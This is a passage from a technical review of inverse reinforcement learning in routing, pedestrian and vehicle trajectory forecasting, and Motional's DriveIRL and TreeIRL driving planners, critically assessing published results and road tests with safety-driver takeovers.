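Segment weights improved the recommendations but did not always give a better model of how drivers choose. Under maximum entropy IRL, switching from the linear reward to segment weights raised exact matches by 4 points, so the model put the right route first more often. But the negative log-likelihood also rose from 4.4 to 26.7, which means the model gave far less probability, on average, to the routes people took. Adding the neural network lowered the negative log-likelihood to 2.9. For a navigation app, only the top route matters, but a traffic planner who needs the share of drivers on each road would have reason to avoid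 the model with segment weights alone.

### Finding errors in the map

Some of the largest segment weights corrected errors in Google's data. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private property because it has a large gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and the recorded trips showed people regularly driving through. IRL added a large positive reward to that segment. Since the model does not allow a total reward above zero, this reward presumably canceled most of the mistaken penalty.

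In Spokane, Washington, the map wrongly showed a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and IRL gave that stretch a large negative reward. In Syracuse, New York, the model restored a road that closes only occasionally, so drivers no longer had to detour through back streets and parking lots.

Such errors are easier to find because the group trained the segment weights with a penalty on their size, which pushes most of them toward zero. A large weight therefore suggests that drivers treat the road very differently than its recorded features would predict. A map editor can sort the segments by weight and inspect the largest. Barnes and colleagues found their examples similarly, by looking at the largest weights in each region. They did not count how many of the large weights were map errors, so it is unclear how much of the 4-point gain came from correcting for map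 errors and how much from real preferences that no feature records.

Counting cars at the gate might also have revealed the Nottingham error, but IRL has the advantage of accounting for where people are going. Ten cars a day may be a lot for a road that leads to three houses but very few for a shortcut that would suit a thousand trips, and the planner provides an expected number to compare with the count. The study did not test IRL against a simpler error detector.

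As in the taxi study, the segment weights don't carry over to other roads. They work for any destination, but only on roads where enough people have driven. Barnes and colleagues also trained reward models without these weights in five cities and tested each one in the other four. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the imported model was less accurate than the local one. The largest gap was 9.1%, when a model from Barcelona was used in Syracuse. The researchers interpret the gaps as evidence of local preferences, but local differences in road design or map data quality could have the same effect.

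### Trips driven under Google's guidance

All the demonstrations came from people who had navigation switched on, so Google Maps had already suggested a route to them. Tran and colleagues object that a platform selected these routes, which may not necessarily reflect the population's preferences.

Suppose that 100 people drive between two places and the app suggests route A. Seventy follow the suggestion without thinking about it. The other 30 choose for themselves, and 20 take route B while 10 take A. That makes 80 trips on A and 20 on B. A model fitted to these trips will score A well above B, as if drivers strongly preferred it, so the app will keep recommending A.

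The study used travel times predicted from historical traffic, so its recommended route could differ from the one the app suggested to a driver on the day. A driver who followed the app at every turn could still count as a mismatch, so the hand-tuned version's match rate of under 43% doesn't show that most people ignore the app's suggestions. For the same reason, some of RHIP's improvement may come from learning to reproduce Google's own live suggestions.

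The Nottingham case is more convincing because drivers went through the gate even though Google Maps was routing people around it. Departures from the suggested route are probably the most informative data, but the study treats every trip alike and does not report separate results for people who left the suggested route. If Google trains later models on trips that an IRL reward has already guided, the problem could grow because more of the data would reflect the earlier model's recommendations.

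### Live tests and current service

A/B experiments, which show the new version to some randomly chosen users and the old one to others, would reveal whether people follow the new suggestions more often or arrive sooner. Barnes mentions live A/B experiments and says that the model gave users "intuitive wins", but the post gives no figures for the experiments. The research paper and its appendix report no live results either, so all the published numbers come from offline evaluation. The paper does state that Google successfully applied the learned reward at large scale in Google Maps, and that the final road scores serve online routing requests.

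Google has since changed other parts of its navigation services. BGR's *The 4 Best New Features Added To Google Maps In 2026* (2026) describes traffic forecasts that let the app avoid congestion before it forms. Better forecasts would improve the travel-time feature whether engineers or IRL set its weight. Khorasani's *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (November 2026) announced help with planning road trips and tips about routes.

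Barnes and colleagues used the same reward for every driver in a region and proposed personalization as a next step. Waze, a navigation app that Google also owns, introduced a form of personalization in July 2026. Mehta (2026) reports in *Waze's latest update is all about Gemini* that the app remembers whether a driver prefers highways with fewer stops or quicker lanes that avoid traffic. Waze also added motorcycle routes through narrow lanes and shortcuts, and human map editors check these routes. A simple record of past choices would be enough for the preference feature, so it is not evidence that Waze uses IRL. It is also unclear from the 2026 announcements whether Google Maps still scores roads with a reward learned by IRL.

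## Forecasting where pedestrians and other vehicles will go

A self-driving car or mobile robot has to predict where nearby people will be over the next few seconds. In Pittsburgh and in Google Maps, the planner worked on a road network with a few turns at each junction. A pedestrian in a parking lot can walk almost anywhere, so researchers lay a grid over the ground and treat each cell as a state. The actions are steps to neighboring cells, and the features describe what is there, such as pavement, grass, a curb or a nearby parked car. IRL then learns from recorded walks how strongly people prefer or avoid each feature, and a planner uses these preferences to calculate the probabilities of different paths, as it did for roads.

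Suppose someone can reach a parked car by walking 60 meters along a sidewalk or 40 meters across the lot. If the penalty per meter is 0.05 on the sidewalk and 0.1 in the lot, the two routes have total penalties of 3 and 4, and under the maximum entropy rule 27% of people take the shortcut. A robot has to predict the route without being given the destination. If there is a 70% probability that the person is going to the car, and the only alternative is a bus stop farther down the sidewalk, the chance that the person crosses the lot is 0.7 × 0.27, or about 19%. A forecasting program repeats this calculation for every cell and every plausible goal, then adds the results for each cell so that the robot can plan around those with high totals.

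Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, used this approach to let a robot balance reaching its goal quickly with staying out of people's way. They report a quantitative improvement and argue that the learned costs still apply after someone rearranges the room, or in a different building, because the costs are attached to features rather than locations. This has since become the main argument for forecasting with rewards.

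### Pedestrians in surveillance video

*Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) applied the method to ordinary video. It used 92 clips from two outdoor scenes, in which people walk to a car, walk away from one, or pass through. An image-labeling program marked nine kinds of surface and object, such as grass, sidewalk, building and car. Each kind supplied four features, one for how likely it was to be at a given spot and three for how close it was. The reward also had three features for the pedestrian tracker's output and a constant for travel time, making 40 weights in total.

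A camera gives only a noisy estimate of where someone is, so Kitani and colleagues treated the true position as unknown and gave the tracker its own features. They learned during training how much to rely on the tracker. The learned reward was higher on sidewalks than in the parking lot, so the forecasts followed the sidewalk even where a diagonal across the lot was shorter.

The main test measured how much probability each model assigned to the steps people took in withheld clips. The table shows the published log-losses converted into an equivalent probability per step.

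| Model | Mean log-loss | Probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1.594 | 20% |
| Features of neighboring cells only | 1.935 | 14% |
| Past movements at the same spot | 2.152 | 12% |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 11% |

Predicting from counts of past movements was hardly better than guessing among nine possible moves, because there were too few recorded walks to cover the grid. IRL did much better, but the test gave the IRL model each person's true destination, which neither of the two learned baselines could use. Some of the gap must come from knowing where the person was headed. Comparing IRL with a planner that knew the destination and penalized only travel time would have isolated the value of the learned weights. Kitani and colleagues include a picture of such a planner's forecast, but no log-loss for it.

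In a separate test, the model also inferred the destination, applying Bayes' rule in the same way as the taxi study. For most activities, the error came close to its minimum once the model was given about 30% of the walk. A scene can have hundreds of candidate goals, and planning separately for each would be slow. Kitani and colleagues avoided this by swapping start and goal, so that one calculation spreading outward from the person covers every goal.

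The same model can also correct a recorded track. A conservative tracker that often lost the pedestrian had a mean error of 52.1 pixels, which fell to 1.4 when the model filled the gaps. For a stronger tracker that tended to drift, the error fell from 19.9 to 5.3 pixels. The model was again given the start and end points of each walk.

### A robotic wheelchair among pedestrians

Kitani and colleagues model the ground and the objects on it but not the other people walking. Two people approaching each other in a hallway both adjust, so a model can't forecast either path alone. A robot that assumes everyone else will keep walking as they are may find no safe way through and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

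*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) learned one reward for a whole encounter, based on everyone's travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to each other and to walls. A second set of weights covers the discrete choices of which side to pass on and whether to cut through a group. The model first assigns a probability to each combination of sides, then to the smooth trajectories within that combination. Splitting the problem this way helps with computation because the trajectories between a left-hand pass and a right-hand pass involve collisions, so a program that samples trajectories by making small changes would rarely get from one to the other.

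For training data, the group used motion capture to record four people for an hour in an 11-by-8-meter area. The four walked between numbered spots, all moving to the next one at a signal. To keep them from thinking about how they walked, the group had them memorize newspaper articles posted at the spots. This produced 81 encounters. A second dataset had 71 encounters from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. On both datasets, the model predicted positions more accurately than three other methods, including the social forces model, in which imaginary forces pull people toward their goals and push them away from each other. All the methods were given the place where each person would end up.

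Ten people also watched 40 animations each and judged whether the movement was human. They accepted as human 79% of the real recordings, 68% of the trajectories from the IRL model and 35% of those from the social forces model.

The physical test used a robotic wheelchair with laser scanners, which replanned up to five times a second. Kretzschmar and colleagues describe three encounters, each with one or two people. In the first, a pedestrian passed an obstacle on the side the model had predicted. In the second, the pedestrian insisted on the other side, and the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way. In the third, two people walking side by side blocked a hallway, and the wheelchair drove on because the model predicted that they would make room, which they did. The researchers assumed that the pedestrians' destinations were known. The encounters show that the method runs on a real robot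 in real time, but they give very little evidence of how often it would fail, and the group did not run a rival planner on the wheelchair.

They made that comparison in simulation, using ten scenarios based on recordings of two pedestrians stepping around a third person. The baseline was a standard path planner that modeled everyone as moving at a constant velocity.

| Planner | Closest approach | Average speed | Time steps with no path |
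|---|---|---|---|
| IRL model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| Standard, keeps 0.2 m away | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| Standard, keeps 0.8 m away | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The simulated pedestrians replayed their recorded movements, in which they had already made room for the third person, whose place each planner took. This favors a planner that expects cooperation. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of expecting cooperation from the benefit of the learned weights, since nobody tested the same joint planner with weights set by hand. A decade later, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) still lists the study among the successful applications of IRL in robotics.

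### Cars merging onto a highway

Merging also combines a discrete choice with a smooth movement. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 80 recorded merges onto Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, for training and another 54 for testing. Their model first predicts whether the merging driver goes in front of the other car or behind it, and whether the driver already in the lane yields or passes. It then predicts the trajectory, using different reward weights for each choice, since a driver merging behind may care more about comfort and less about speed. When the driver merges in front, one feature of the reward is courtesy, measured by how much the maneuver reduces the other driver's reward.

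The forecast also depends on what the other car is about to do. A self-driving car can therefore predict how a driver would respond to each of its possible plans, which also helps it choose how to move.

Sun and colleagues compared the model with two methods that infer no reward. They used a score that penalizes errors more heavily when they matter more for safety, so lower scores are better. Three of the five people who devised the score also wrote this study.

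| Error | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | Hierarchical IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| On what the driver actually did | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive moves | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| On dangerous moves | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Published total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

The three IRL errors add up to 0.199, so the published total is slightly off, but the ranking is the same. IRL has the lowest total error but the highest error in predicting what the driver actually did. Its error of 0.112 on that measure is what a model would get by always giving the true outcome a probability of 67%, while the neural network's 0.056 corresponds to 76%. Whether IRL did best therefore depends on how much extra weight the safety-related errors deserve. The predicted trajectories had a mean error of 0.62 meters over a three-second forecast on 20 test cases, with no other method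 for comparison.

### Forecasting without a known goal

Deo and Trivedi (2020), in *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans*, identify two weaknesses in the older grid methods: they need a known goal, and they predict which cells someone will cross but not when. The lack of timing is a serious problem for a car, which has to predict whether the crosswalk will be occupied two seconds from now.

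Their solution to the first problem is to let the person stop anywhere. Every cell gets a reward for passing through and a separate reward for being the goal, and the planner gains a fifth action, "end," beside the four directions. The probability of stopping follows the usual choice rule:

P(end here) = exp(g) / (exp(g) + Σ exp(V of next cell))

Here g is the cell's goal reward, V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible continuations from a neighboring cell, and the formula sums over the four neighbors. A single calculation then gives both goals and paths. A neural network computes both rewards from an overhead image of the scene and the person's or vehicle's recent motion, so a place where the sidewalk leaves the picture can get a high goal reward without anyone labeling it.

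To get the timing, Deo and Trivedi sample many plans from the 25-by-25 grid and feed them to a second neural network, which turns each plan into a smooth trajectory with a time for every position. They then group these trajectories into a few representative forecasts.

Deo and Trivedi tested the system on two public datasets, one of pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic on a university campus and the other of vehicles in cities. The usual benchmark lets a model submit several forecasts and scores only the one closest to the truth, so absurd forecasts among the others don't lower the score. They therefore also measured how often forecasts left the road. The system beat previous results on several measures and was competitive on the rest, and its clearest lead was in keeping forecasts on plausible ground. However, its second network was trained directly on recorded trajectories, so the scores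 reflect a hybrid system rather than inverse reinforcement learning alone.

### Predicting trajectories directly

Most forecasters no longer infer a reward. In driving, one way to do without it came from the mathematics of IRL. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from the result that inferring a maximum entropy reward and then optimizing it amounts, under certain assumptions, to matching how often the expert meets each situation and takes each action. Their method therefore matches these frequencies directly. It trains two networks against each other, as in the adversarial IRL used on Shanghai taxis, but doesn't extract a reward at the end.

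Bhattacharyya and colleagues give three reasons for the change: older methods allowed only a narrow class of rewards, needed features designed by hand, and had to solve a reinforcement learning problem repeatedly. They trained on 15 minutes of traffic on Highway 101 in Los Angeles and tested on the next 30. They wanted to populate simulators with realistic drivers, and they consider ordinary trajectory predictors unsuitable for this because small errors compound over a long simulation.

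Compounding errors matter less when a car forecasts only the next few seconds and updates the forecast many times a second. For this task, the simplest approach, training a network to output the future trajectory, prevailed. Early networks trained to minimize average error would average the possible futures. If half of all drivers pass a traffic island on the left and half on the right, such a network predicts a path through the middle. Later networks output several trajectories with a probability for each, which removed one of IRL's advantages.

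*Multiple Futures Prediction* (2019) is a fairly early example. On Argoverse, a public driving dataset, its network predicted three seconds of motion from the previous two. Its average error was about 1.4 meters without any tuning for the dataset, compared with 2.25 meters for the best official baseline and 3.55 meters for assuming constant velocity. Waymo, the self-driving company, went further with two models, neither of which infers a reward. Wayformer (2022) uses attention to combine the map, the traffic lights and the nearby road users. MotionLM (2023) writes the motions of several vehicles as sequences of tokens and predicts them together, much as a language model predicts words.

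Datasets had grown much larger since 2012. Argoverse has more than 300,000 scenarios, while the IRL studies used 92 clips and 134 merges. Assuming that people plan toward goals helps a great deal when data are scarce, because the assumption makes up for missing examples. With hundreds of thousands of examples, a network can learn most of the same regularities without that assumption, along with habits that no one would have thought to write down as features.

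Forecasts also came to cover shorter periods. Kitani and colleagues predicted whole walks, which depend heavily on the destination. A car traveling at 15 meters per second covers 45 meters in three seconds, and where it ends up depends mostly on its speed, its lane and the car in front.

Interaction is especially hard for grid planners to handle. On a 25-by-25 grid, one person can be in 625 places, two people in 390,625 combinations of places, and four people in about 153 billion. Kretzschmar and colleagues avoided the grid, but the number of ways for people to pass each other also grows exponentially with the number of people and obstacles, so they considered only the most likely ones. A network that takes all the road users as input doesn't have to enumerate combinations of places or ways of passing.

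Direct methods can also handle unknown goals. In *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction*, Rehder and Kloeden (2015) treated the pedestrian's destination as a hidden variable and used a planner to find a path to it. *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* (2021) also uses a goal, but estimates the goal and its effect on the path with a two-channel neural network.

IRL still appears in forecasters tested on current benchmarks. In *Foresight in Motion*, Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe most current forecasters as imitative, meaning that they output trajectories or endpoints directly, and object that few reason explicitly about what a driver intends. Their system runs maximum entropy IRL on a grid around the vehicle, samples many plans from the learned reward, and passes them to a modern network that produces the final trajectories. They report highly competitive results on Argoverse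 and on nuScenes, the city-driving dataset that Deo and Trivedi also used, with the largest gains in assigning confidence to the right forecast. A learned reward can therefore still help a competitive forecaster as one component among several, but the benchmark scores don't show how much it contributes, because the encoder and decoder are also new.

### Do rewards transfer better to new places?

People who favor learning rewards reply that benchmarks understate their value, since a learned preference for sidewalks should hold on a street the system has never seen. Kitani and colleagues tested this by using the weights learned in each of their two scenes to make forecasts in the other. The swapped weights raised the mean error from 9.9 to 10.4 pixels in the first scene but lowered it from 9.0 to 7.5 in the second, probably because the first scene had supplied more walks to learn from. The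 result is encouraging, but the study covered only two scenes with the same three activities and did not transfer any other method for comparison.

The ambiguity of rewards also matters more in a new place, as it did when the fourth route opened in the three-route town. If the sidewalks in the training videos are also the spots farthest from parked cars, pedestrians could be choosing sidewalks or avoiding the cars, and the forecasts may be wrong on a street with cars parked along the curb. Bajgar and colleagues point out that large-scale applications of IRL generally use a single reward even though several fit, so the forecasts don't reflect this uncertainty.

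Deo and Trivedi offer better evidence, because they compared their system with direct forecasters on scenes where it had no earlier trajectories to learn from, and its forecasts stayed on the road more often. But the pedestrian scenes all come from one campus, so even the new ones are fairly similar to those the system learned from.

Direct models do fail in some situations outside their training data, but not in all of them, which weakens the argument against them. Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019), in *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors*, trained a direct model on interactions at a roundabout, and it gave reasonable forecasts at an entrance missing from the training data. They then invented four scenarios with a car approaching at different speeds. In two of them, more than half of the forecasts ended in a collision, although either driver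 could have avoided it by braking. Adding trajectories from a planner with an IRL reward, and reweighting all the forecasts by that reward, cut the share of predicted collisions in one scenario from 70% to 30%. Hu and colleagues kept some collisions on purpose, because real drivers make mistakes that a model assuming rational driving will miss. The right share is unknown because the scenarios were artificial and there are no real drivers to check the forecasts against. The researchers can also push the collision rate close to zero just by adding more of the planner's trajectories.

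## Choosing a self-driving car's trajectory on Las Vegas roads

After a self-driving car forecasts what nearby road users will do, it must choose its own next move. In a conventional planner, engineers write the formula that scores the options and tune its weights by hand, and a change that helps in one situation often makes the driving worse in another. Motional, a self-driving company that Hyundai owns, tried learning the score from human drivers instead, as did Baidu and Aurora. Motional tested the result on public roads in Las Vegas.

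*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, the first of Motional's two systems. The paper calls it the first learning-based planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using IRL.

### Proposing, filtering and scoring

In DriveIRL, a hand-written program first proposes 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, which are possible motions of the car over the next few seconds. The candidates all follow the planned route and differ mainly in acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². If the car has drifted off the center of its lane, every candidate steers it back, which limits distribution shift, a problem for behavioral cloning.

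A safety filter then discards any candidate that would bring the car within 1.5 meters of the vehicle ahead. The calculation assumes that the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes firmly, while every other vehicle brakes harder.

A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score. For each candidate, the network receives six kinds of features:

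- the time until a predicted collision
- the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead
- the largest jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes
- the largest sideways acceleration
- how well the candidate continues the car's motion over the past second
- how closely it keeps to the speed limit

The network has only about 88,700 adjustable parameters, because the hand-written parts already take care of steering along the route and avoiding obvious collisions.

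A skilled driver provided the demonstrations in Motional's own car. The group extracted 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in all, and used three-fifths of them for training. It left out lane changes because it mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic.

In simulations based on withheld scenarios, DriveIRL without the filter stayed an average of 2.4 meters from the human driver's path, compared with 4.5 meters for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. DriveIRL also had slightly fewer collisions, but IDM scored better on comfort. The study did not test a hand-tuned score on the same candidates, so its results don't show how much learning the score helped and how much having good candidates did.

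### IRL as classification

The maximum entropy rule takes much less computation here, because Z sums exp(score) over a hundred or so candidates instead of every path through a road network, and the computer doesn't have to solve a planning problem between updates. On a short list, the rule is also the standard formula for classification, in which a network assigns a probability to each possible answer and training raises the probability of the right one. Suppose a car is approaching stopped traffic and can brake gently now, brake hard now, or wait and brake hard later. If the scores are 2, 0 and 1, the probabilities are 67%, 9% and 24%. If the human driver braked gently, a training step raises the first score and lowers the other two, the third more than the second because its probability was higher.

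The human driver's exact path is not among the candidate trajectories, so Phan-Minh and colleagues treat the nearest safe candidate as the right answer. When they used the human path itself as the right answer, the comfort score in simulation fell from 0.84 to 0.55, probably because the network had learned to recognize details of real recordings that none of the candidates have. The collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036 when they allowed possibly unsafe candidates to count as right answers.

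They also multiply the loss on each example by (1 − P)², where P is the probability of the right candidate. An example with P = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual loss, and one with P = 0.1 keeps 81%. This keeps long stretches of easy driving from outweighing the rare hard cases.

Whether this still counts as IRL is debatable. The method does infer a score from expert behavior, and it uses the maximum entropy formula. Unlike ordinary cloning, the network scores each candidate trajectory by its features, so it can also score trajectories that were not in its training data.

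But because hard examples get extra weight, the fitted model no longer has to match the average features of human driving, which was the central property of maximum entropy IRL. The score is also trained only to distinguish between candidates proposed by one program, so it may be meaningless for other trajectories. Road preferences learned from taxi drivers can be used in any route planner, but Motional has not shown that its driving score can be reused in this way. Its later system retrains the scorer for a new set of candidates and still plans with a reward that engineers wrote. The training objective can reasonably be called IRL, but "learned ranking" describes what the car does more accurately.

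### Letting a tree search propose the candidates

On average over six seconds, the nearest of DriveIRL's candidates was only about 0.3 meters from the human path, while the one the network chose was 1.2 meters away. The candidates worked less well in difficult moments. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *TreeIRL* that most of the candidates brake or accelerate too much for any given situation. Sometimes none of them is suitable, and the safety filter may even reject them all.

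TreeIRL, Motional's second system, keeps the design but replaces the fixed list with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go. Every half second, the simulated car can pick one of five values of jerk. An eight-second plan has 16 such choices, which gives about 153 billion possible plans, so the search explores only the promising ones. It works as follows:

1. Starting from the present, the search follows the choices that have earned high rewards so far, with some preference for those it has rarely tried.
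2. When it reaches a new situation, it estimates the value by letting IDM drive for the rest of the eight seconds.
3. It passes the result back to all the earlier choices on that branch and starts again.
4. After 400 rounds, it takes 100 plans, beginning with the most visited branches, and sends them to the IRL scorer.

Engineers set the reward inside the search by hand. It penalizes jerk, acceleration, driving well below the speed limit, collisions, and stopping too close to or too far from the vehicle ahead. The search is therefore an ordinary planner that could drive the car by itself, and the IRL scorer picks the most human-like of the 100 plans. The search and the scorer may both select slowing down for a merging car, but the scorer can select a plan that brakes gradually. The search does not guarantee that all 100 plans are safe.

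Computing time was the main obstacle to using tree search on a real car. Motional wanted a new plan at least every 100 milliseconds. A version that used a neural network throughout the search took 912 milliseconds per plan, while the version with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) took 10 milliseconds.

Tomov and colleagues trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving. To find the candidate nearest the human path, they gave more weight to the first moments of each trajectory, because a driver's later behavior may depend on unforeseeable events, such as a light turning green. They also gave speed errors five times their usual weight.

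### Direct imitation and self-play in simulation

Tomov and colleagues compared seven planners on 7,051 scenarios from about 40 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. One was PBP, a network that learned to output a trajectory by direct imitation. Another was based on Gigaflow, which learns by self-play, with one policy driving every car in a simulator and improving by trial and error on a hand-written reward. Gigaflow's code was not available, so Motional built its own version. The table leaves out IDM.

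| Planner | At-fault collisions per 100 scenarios | Times off the road per 100 scenarios | Scenarios within comfort limits | Mean distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBP (direct imitation) | 5 | 3 | 97% | 3.86 m |
| Gigaflow (Motional's version) | 1 | 11 | 38% | 8.44 m |
| Tree search alone | 1 | 1 | 98% | 3.82 m |
| DriveIRL | 1 | 1 | 99% | 3.53 m |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 1 | 1 | 93% | 3.56 m |
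| TreeIRL | 1 | 1 | 98% | 3.75 m |

Direct imitation (PBP) had the most collisions, but tree search alone had as few as the IRL planners, so the safety advantage over PBP doesn't depend on inferring a reward. The four planners at the bottom of the table all choose from trajectories that follow the lane, which may be enough to explain the advantage. PBP is also a weak representative of direct imitation, because it is a forecasting model that the group used as a planner. TreeIRL uses PBP to encode the scene and predict where other vehicles will go.

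The Gigaflow result is even weaker evidence about self-play. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that the original Gigaflow surpassed earlier systems on several driving benchmarks, so the poor comfort and frequent departures from the road may come from the reimplementation. The road tests included neither PBP nor Gigaflow.

The IRL scorer made a clearer difference in 134 scenarios where another car cut in abruptly. Tree search alone collided in 31% of them and TreeIRL in 19%. Part of the improvement may come from the scorer's use of an encoding of the whole scene, since the search considers only the vehicle ahead. DriveIRL collided in 34% without its safety filter and 16% with it, but the filtered version braked less comfortably than TreeIRL.

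### Takeovers on public roads

In DriveIRL's first road test, on the Las Vegas Strip in 2022, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route without the safety filter, and the safety driver intervened twice because of the car's behavior. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver did not intervene for that reason. The driver steered the remaining miles mostly because the test rules required it, for instance in construction zones.

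The 2025 test covered 536 miles in Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars and gives a better idea of how often the planners fail. Its main measure was the safety takeover, in which the safety driver intervenes because the car's behavior seems unsafe. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates, assuming for the last column that each takeover had only one cause.

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Takeovers | Vehicle ahead | Cut-in | Traffic light | Other |
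|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.43 | 45 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.68 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

A planner that averages one takeover every 6.76 miles would complete about 36% of 6.9-mile drives without one, so the 2022 drive without a takeover was weak evidence of safety.

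TreeIRL went about 12 times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues describe its safety as close to two orders of magnitude (nearly 100 times) better, which fits only some types of failure. DriveIRL needed a takeover because of the vehicle ahead every 2.57 miles, while TreeIRL needed none in 268.4 miles, a ratio of more than 100. The ratio is more than 50 for cut-ins but only about 8 for traffic lights. Even the largest ratio is uncertain, because a planner that failed once every 90 miles on average would have about a 5% chance of driving 268 miles without a failure.

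Most of TreeIRL's remaining takeovers were of other kinds. Takeovers of these other kinds occurred about once every 24 miles, compared with once every 17 for tree search alone and once every 29 for DriveIRL with the filter. The counts are too small to rank the three systems.

Comparing TreeIRL with tree search alone gives the best measure of what IRL contributed, because both planners used the same search and the same software for smoothing the chosen trajectory. Adding the scorer increased the distance between takeovers by a factor of 2.3. If takeovers are independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1 to 4.8, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The group did not try a simpler way of choosing among the 100 plans, such as taking the smoothest one that keeps up with traffic.

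The scorer also seems to have made the ride more comfortable. The people in the car reported jerky driving once every 13.4 miles with TreeIRL and once every 2.8 miles with tree search alone. The difference was smaller in the car's own data. Brake taps, defined by a threshold on jerk, occurred about once every 1.1 miles with both planners. With TreeIRL, harsh braking was only slightly rarer, and mild uncomfortable braking was about half as frequent. Both versions of DriveIRL had less of this mild braking than TreeIRL in the car's data, although Tomov and colleagues write that the road results favor TreeIRL on all metrics.

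The comparison with DriveIRL is harder to interpret. The group rebuilt DriveIRL for these tests with PBP as its encoder, so the results don't show how well the small 2022 network would have done. They also gave DriveIRL different smoothing software, after finding that each planner drove better with a different program. The 12-fold gain therefore reflects both a new way of proposing candidate trajectories and a change in smoothing software. Both systems have an IRL scorer, so adding IRL can't explain the gain.

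### Limits of the tests

All four planners controlled only the car's speed along the center of its lane, while other software handled the steering. Lane changes and moving over to pass an obstacle were left for future work, although many of the harder decisions in city driving involve these maneuvers. The safety record therefore applies only to following traffic and stopping at lights in one metropolitan area.

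A car that needs a takeover every 18 miles could not operate without a person ready to intervene. A distance of 268 miles is also far too short to estimate how often serious crashes would happen.

A takeover reflects the safety driver's judgment, and drivers differ in how long they will wait for the car to react. Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in simulation and found that many would not have ended in a collision. They argue that takeovers still measure how safe the ride feels, which matters to passengers. But the drivers worked with the developers and may have known which planner was running, since the paper does not describe any effort to hide it. If the drivers trusted the newer planner more, they may have given it longer to brake.

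The drivers' expectations might help explain why the two planners differed much less in simulation than on the road. In 717 detailed simulations of the complete driving system, front collisions occurred in about 3% of runs with TreeIRL and 5% with DriveIRL. The simulations had a different bias, because the surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the planner. An independent team could repeat the road test with drivers who don't know which planner is running, to measure how much of the road result came from the drivers' expectations.

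### Motional's current planner

Motional published both systems as research, and neither appears to have been its commercial planner at the time. In *Technical Speaking* in February, Hu (2025) was still describing the company's move away from rule-based planning. In March, while commercial operations were on hold, a Motional executive told Tech Brew (2025) that the main focus was introducing machine learning into the planning software.

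The planner that Hu describes resembles DriveIRL. A network encodes the scene, a generator proposes trajectories, and a ranking model evaluates them for safety, comfort and human-likeness. An IRL scorer could help the ranking model judge human-likeness, but Hu does not mention IRL. According to Hu's post, training also includes simulated driving over many steps and reinforcement learning with explicit reward functions that engineers designed for safety, comfort and traffic rules.

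Motional has since moved toward larger models that combine several parts of the driving system. Hyundai Motor Group's *Motional's Las Vegas Robotaxi Pilot* describes the current robotaxi as running a new end-to-end system powered by "Large Driving Models." But Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, told Tech Brew in January (2026) that the company was "somewhere in the middle" between many specialized models and a single end-to-end one.

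In the post *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports road tests of a method for explaining a planner's decisions, using an earlier experimental version of Motional's deep-learning planner. In one test, the car stopped for a cyclist because a separate safety backup applied the brakes. The learned planner had not based its decision on the cyclist. Tomov does not say whether the planner used IRL, but the incident shows that a car's safe behavior may not come from its learned component.

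On December 2, 2026, Motional began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in fully driverless cars (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). The service covers the Strip and downtown but not yet the airport (Modern Robotics, 2026, *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*). Motional's public descriptions show that its recent planners rank trajectories partly by how human they look, but they do not establish that these cars use a scorer trained by IRL. The evidence for DriveIRL and TreeIRL therefore goes no further than physical tests with a safety driver.

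## Tuning and ranking driving behavior at Baidu and Aurora

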